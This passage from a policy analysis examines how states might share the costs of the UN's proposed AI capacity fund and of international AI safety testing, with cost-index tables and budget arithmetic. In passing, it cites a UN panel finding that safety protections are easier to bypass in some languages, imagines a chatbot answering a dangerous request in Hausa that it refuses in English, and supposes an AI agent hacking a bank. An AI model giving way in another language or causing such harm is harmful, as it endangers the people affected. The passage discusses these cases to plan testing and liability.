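| Ethiopia | 0 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| Rest of the world | 360 | 767 | 1,174 |

At equal weights, the fund would cost about $4 per person in the United States, 31 cents in China and less than 5 cents in India. Guterres expects the money to last two to four years, so the United States would pay between $340 million and $690 million a year.

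If the index counted only capacity, measured at market exchange rates, the American bill would rise to about $1 billion. China's would fall from $582 million to about $320 million, and India's from $105 million to little more than $1 million.

### What the fund would buy

Guterres described the fund in his 2025 report to the United Nations General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. He sorted countries into five tiers of "AI maturity", from tier 0, where electricity and internet connections are unreliable and hardly anyone in government or business has AI expertise, to tier 4, where companies train their own large models. The fund would start with the two lowest tiers, which private investors mostly avoid because the returns are too low for the risk.

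Each tier 0 country would get what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". It would have enough skills, computing power, data and ready-made models to try out AI safely, for example in a health ministry, as well as a national strategy and the means to take part in international talks. A national AI centre would typically manage the shared equipment and run the training. In 2024, 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy, including 84% of the least developed countries.

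Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1, and his New Delhi target is $3 billion. He did not say how many countries that covers or give a cost for each, so the estimate is more a starting point for negotiation than a calculation of needs.

He did write that the minimum would be of similar size everywhere at first, which allows a rough check. The UN classes 92 members as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island developing states. Split equally, $3 billion would give each about $33 million. A country that spent a third of that on computing would get about 360 H100-equivalents at the cost of the new data centre in Abu Dhabi ($30,000 per H100-equivalent). If all 92 countries did this, together they would add less than 0.1% to the world's AI compute.

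World compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so such a cluster would also lose 97% of its share of the total in four years if it stayed the same size. Old chips would still be useful, but somebody else would have to pay to replace them if the fund closed once it had met its goals, as Guterres wants.

Nigeria might pay into the fund and receive nothing from it. At equal weights it would owe $8 million, but it is not among the 92 countries that are landlocked, small islands or least developed. Unless the fund chose recipients by tier alone, Nigeria would subsidise Kazakhstan, which is landlocked and has a much higher average income.

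The index would also charge countries for donated chips. If a donor gave Ethiopia a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, Ethiopia's bill would rise from $13,000 to about $47,000, because the base case counts chips toward the country where they are located. The increase is trivial, but countries shouldn't owe more for receiving aid, and negotiators could prevent this by leaving donated chips out of the count.

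Guterres proposed only voluntary ways of raising the money, because governments had asked for that. Core funding would come from governments and foundations "based on their capacity to contribute", but he didn't say how to measure that capacity. Read literally, the phrase would mean using the right-hand column of the table, where China owes as much as the United States.

Large technology platforms could also contribute 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion to $30 trillion of transactions. Guterres cites the airline ticket charge that funds Unitaid, a global health agency, as a model. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would need 23 years to raise $3 billion.

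Creditors could also cancel a poor country's debts on condition that it spends the same amount on AI. If the debtor was never going to repay in full, this would cost the creditor less than the debt's face value, so an index that credited these swaps at face value would overstate the creditor's contribution.

### No pledges yet

In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Guterres promised recommendations for the fund "soon", according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Four months later, no government appears to have made a public pledge. He spoke again on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Barbados, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still describes the fund as his proposal. He leaves office at the end of December.

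The Barbados summit ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of developing countries, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no sums. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips, which would spare each small country the cost of its own data centre. Third World Network reports that civil society groups had asked for something similar, a "global facility for public compute" for researchers from developing countries. Developing countries have grown impatient with announcements. The South Centre, their intergovernmental think tank, asked for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026).

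Their impatience has some basis. In April 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, 20 times the size of the one Guterres wants. He noted in his report that several such announcements had been made without an identified source of money. Even if the African fund were set up and covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

A second UN project, a network of national centres that share training and expertise, has got further. It opened in Geneva on 5 July with nearly 30 centres and organisations from 19 countries, according to *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (Zong, 2026). By the time of the Shanghai speech, more than 20 countries had nominated centres, by Guterres's count. Fudan University in Shanghai, which hosts the Chinese centre, led much of the preparation and helped draft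 the operating rules. Institutions from India, Ethiopia and Germany also signed the cooperation framework, but Zong lists no American signatory. Joining the network does not commit a country to pay into the fund.

The American position leaves little room for a UN-run fund. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. In September he told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States could pay for training and computers abroad without accepting global governance, since a grant does not regulate the giver. But Guterres would place UN bodies on the fund's steering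 committee, and Washington might find it easier to accept a World Bank fund, where larger contributors have more votes.

China supports a leading role for the UN. Chinese diplomat Shen Jian welcomed the network at its launch, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network* (2026). However, supporting an institution costs less than contributing to it, and China has an obvious reason to avoid the fund's phrase about capacity to contribute.

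### Paying for tests and inspections

Nobody seems to have set a similar target for international work on AI safety, so the figure used here is an assumed $500 million a year for testing frontier models, inspecting data centres and publishing research. This is about the same as the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) regular budget, which was a little over €400 million a year in the mid-2020s. More than a third of that budget pays for nuclear inspections. An AI inspectorate would have fewer companies to visit, but it would need expensive computing power and would compete with those companies for staff.

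| $ million a year | Frontier training only | All compute only | Equal weights | Capacity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 440 | 360 | 229 | 98 |
| China | 60 | 50 | 74 | 97 |
| European Union | 0 | 25 | 56 | 87 |
| India | 0 | 5 | 11 | 18 |
| Ethiopia | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Known public budgets are far smaller. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million in 2025, or nearly $90 million. China's counterpart is an association of research bodies and does not appear to publish a budget, so it cannot be compared with the Chinese bill of $74 million. The American and British figures are one to two years old and exclude research grants, military work and the companies' own testing.

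Even if the American institute's budget has grown fivefold since 2024, the United States would owe more than four times the enlarged budget under equal weights. Britain, by contrast, has roughly 2.5% of world capacity and would owe about $11 million, an eighth of what its institute spends, if it hosted as much as 2% of the compute. If the American institute were as large relative to the economy as the British one, it would cost about $700 million a year, more than this whole international budget.

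IAEA members pay compulsory contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, and poorer members pay a reduced share of inspection costs. The United States pays about a quarter of the total. Under the AI index with equal weights, it would pay nearly twice that share.

### Which duty rests on which measure

Responsibility is the natural basis for deciding who pays for harm. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country. No index is needed if investigators can trace the attack to a company that can pay, because that company should pay everything. Under an index with equal weights, China would pay 14.7% of the bill for harm caused by an American company's agent, and Barbados would pay a small part of its own compensation.

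The index becomes useful when nobody can trace the attacker, or when the company is bankrupt. In shipping, if a tanker owner cannot cover the damage from an oil spill, an international fund pays, and the companies that receive oil by sea finance the fund in proportion to the tonnage they receive. An equivalent fund for AI would charge states by compute alone and ignore income, because a rich country without AI data centres has done nothing to make the attack more likely.

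Developers also create the cost of testing by training the models that governments have to test, so a country's share of frontier training is a better guide to what it should pay than its share of all chips. On that measure, the United States and China would together cover the whole $500 million. General safety research is a public good, so ability to pay is still a better basis for dividing its cost.

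Transfers rest mainly on capacity, because the reason to help is that others can afford to. An Ethiopian university lacks chips because Ethiopia is poor, and it would have about as few if American companies had built half as many data centres. Two rival arguments would change this basis. If AI takes work away from poor countries, as some economists fear, part of the transfer is compensation and should follow responsibility. Guterres makes the other argument when he calls the fund an investment in "shared prosperity" instead of charity. If the aim is to create new markets, the companies that will sell into them should pay, and the index does not measure future sales.

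Some spending counts as both safety funding and a transfer. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel recommends tests written with native speakers. Suppose Nigerian researchers find that an American chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa. Training those researchers is a transfer, but the flaw is the developer's, so it would be odd to charge Europe for finding it just because Europe is rich.

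### Whether one share can serve both

A single combined share can collect the right amount from every state for two funds at once, but only at one particular weight. Let T be the yearly cost of transfers, which states divide by capacity share C, and S the yearly cost of safety work, which they divide by responsibility share R. A state then owes:

T × C + S × R = (T + S) × [w × C + (1 − w) × R], with w = T / (T + S)

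The weight on capacity must therefore equal the fraction of the money that goes to transfers. If states spend the $3 billion on transfers over three years and $500 million a year on safety, that fraction is two-thirds. Equal weights would be right only if the two budgets were the same size.

| $ million a year | Transfers by capacity | Safety by responsibility | Total | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
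| United States | 195 | 360 | 555 | 686 |
| China | 194 | 50 | 244 | 221 |
| European Union | 174 | 25 | 199 | 168 |
| India | 35 | 5 | 40 | 34 |
| Everyone else | 402 | 60 | 462 | 392 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Equal weights would overcharge the United States by $131 million a year, nearly a quarter of what it would owe under separate funds, and undercharge everyone else. The error depends on the budgets. If states doubled the safety budget to $1 billion, equal weights would produce the same charges as separate funds. If they then closed the transfer fund, equal weights would heavily undercharge the United States.

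Negotiators could recalculate the weight whenever a budget changed, but keeping separate accounts for safety funding and transfers is simpler. It would also let a state accept one duty and refuse the other. An American government hostile to the UN might still pay $360 million towards testing models that could attack American networks, but a single share would force it to accept both duties or neither. Separate accounts would also protect the transfers, because a dispute over how many smuggled chips count as Chinese could hold up a combined budget for months.

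The argument for using a single share for safety funding and transfers is political, because poorer states may agree to inspections only if the money for transfers is part of the same package. But a treaty can make one payment conditional on the other without using the same percentages for both.

### Objections to transfers

**A state could raise its share from the companies that profit.** Most AI chips belong to a handful of companies, and Guterres says that power is moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". A levy on compute would spare taxpayers, who did not choose to build data centres. Spread over the compute now in the United States, a bill of $458 million comes to about $14 a year per H100-equivalent, too little to make a company relocate.

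The stronger part of the objection is that governments might never impose the levy. Buyers could then try to collect the money directly. Mottley wants the right to cut off an AI model in an emergency to be a condition of sale, and buyers could also require a payment into a fund. Barbados has about 280,000 people and little bargaining power, so this would work only if many countries bought together.

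**Transfers may spread dangerous capabilities.** Equal grants to the 92 countries would be too small to make training a serious worry. A country that spent its entire $33 million on chips would have about 1,100 H100-equivalents. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in training, well above the conservative figure that Bornstein and Bedi use. At half the rated speed, the country's chips would take about six years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is near the size at which several governments' rules begin to apply. Regional pools need more care, because spending all $3 billion on chips at one site would buy 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 16 such runs a year.

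Diversion is a more practical risk, because a chip delivered to a country with weak customs controls may not stay there. But if the 92 countries spent a third of the money on computing, they would receive about 33,000 H100-equivalents, 5% of the estimated number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Donors could offer time on remote machines instead, and Guterres suggests a mixture of chips and remote access for the lowest tiers. Donors can monitor and withdraw remote access more easily, so a recipient might not want to run its hospitals on it.

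Skills and models are harder to contain than chips, and a person who can adapt a model for crop diseases can adapt it for fraud. But countries left without expertise could not tell whether the systems their citizens already use were safe.

**Spending at home or giving models away may count as payment.** Chen Jiachang, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told a UN meeting in May that China pursues an "open-source, innovation-driven approach to AI", according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026). China could argue that its free models are already worth more than $441 million. Guterres agrees that open models save poor countries time and money, and would accept in-kind contributions such as training courses and computing credits.

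It is hard to decide how much credit a country should get for a released model. If the model were credited at its training cost, a few releases could cancel the debt of any country with a large AI industry, including the United States. If it were credited at the extra cost of letting Ethiopians download it, it would be worth almost nothing. The developer would probably have released it anyway, and most of its users would live in richer countries. A workable rule would credit only what a recipient has asked for, at the cost of providing it, and cap such credits at perhaps half of what a country owes.

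Training courses are easier to price, but it is no easier to put a value on their results. Guterres reports that over 87% of graduates from a German course for officials "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". It is hard to see how an individual official implements a national strategy, so a donor could claim very little credit on this evidence.

Domestic investment should not count towards transfers. The European Union announced €200 billion for AI in early 2025, about 600 times what it would owe the fund. Domestic safety research could reasonably count, but only towards the safety account and only if the researchers publish it.

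A voluntary fund creates no legal debt. In the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, governments asked only for "innovative voluntary financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). Without a treaty, a share of 45.8% is a standard by which others can judge a donor.

Such standards have had limited effect in climate finance, where the United States paid 12% of what the obliged donors gave. If it paid 12% of the AI fund, it would give $360 million and leave a gap of about $1 billion. If it paid nothing and everyone else paid their own shares, the fund would raise $1.6 billion, still within the range that Guterres thought useful. To reach $3 billion without the United States, China would have to pay about $810 million and India $124 million, and neither has a reason to volunteer.

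Countries could turn voluntary promises into debts, as they already do in vaccine finance. Donor countries sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, so the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money at once. The donors' payments go to the bondholders. Guterres suggests similar bonds for AI. An American pledge of $1.4 billion would cost about $137 million a year over ten years, before interest, and no later government could drop it without defaulting.

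He thinks the bonds would suit data centres in particular, because these need a lot of money at the start. Chips do not last for decades as buildings and power lines do, so a donor that signed a 20-year pledge in 2027 would still be paying in 2046 for machines the recipient had scrapped long before.
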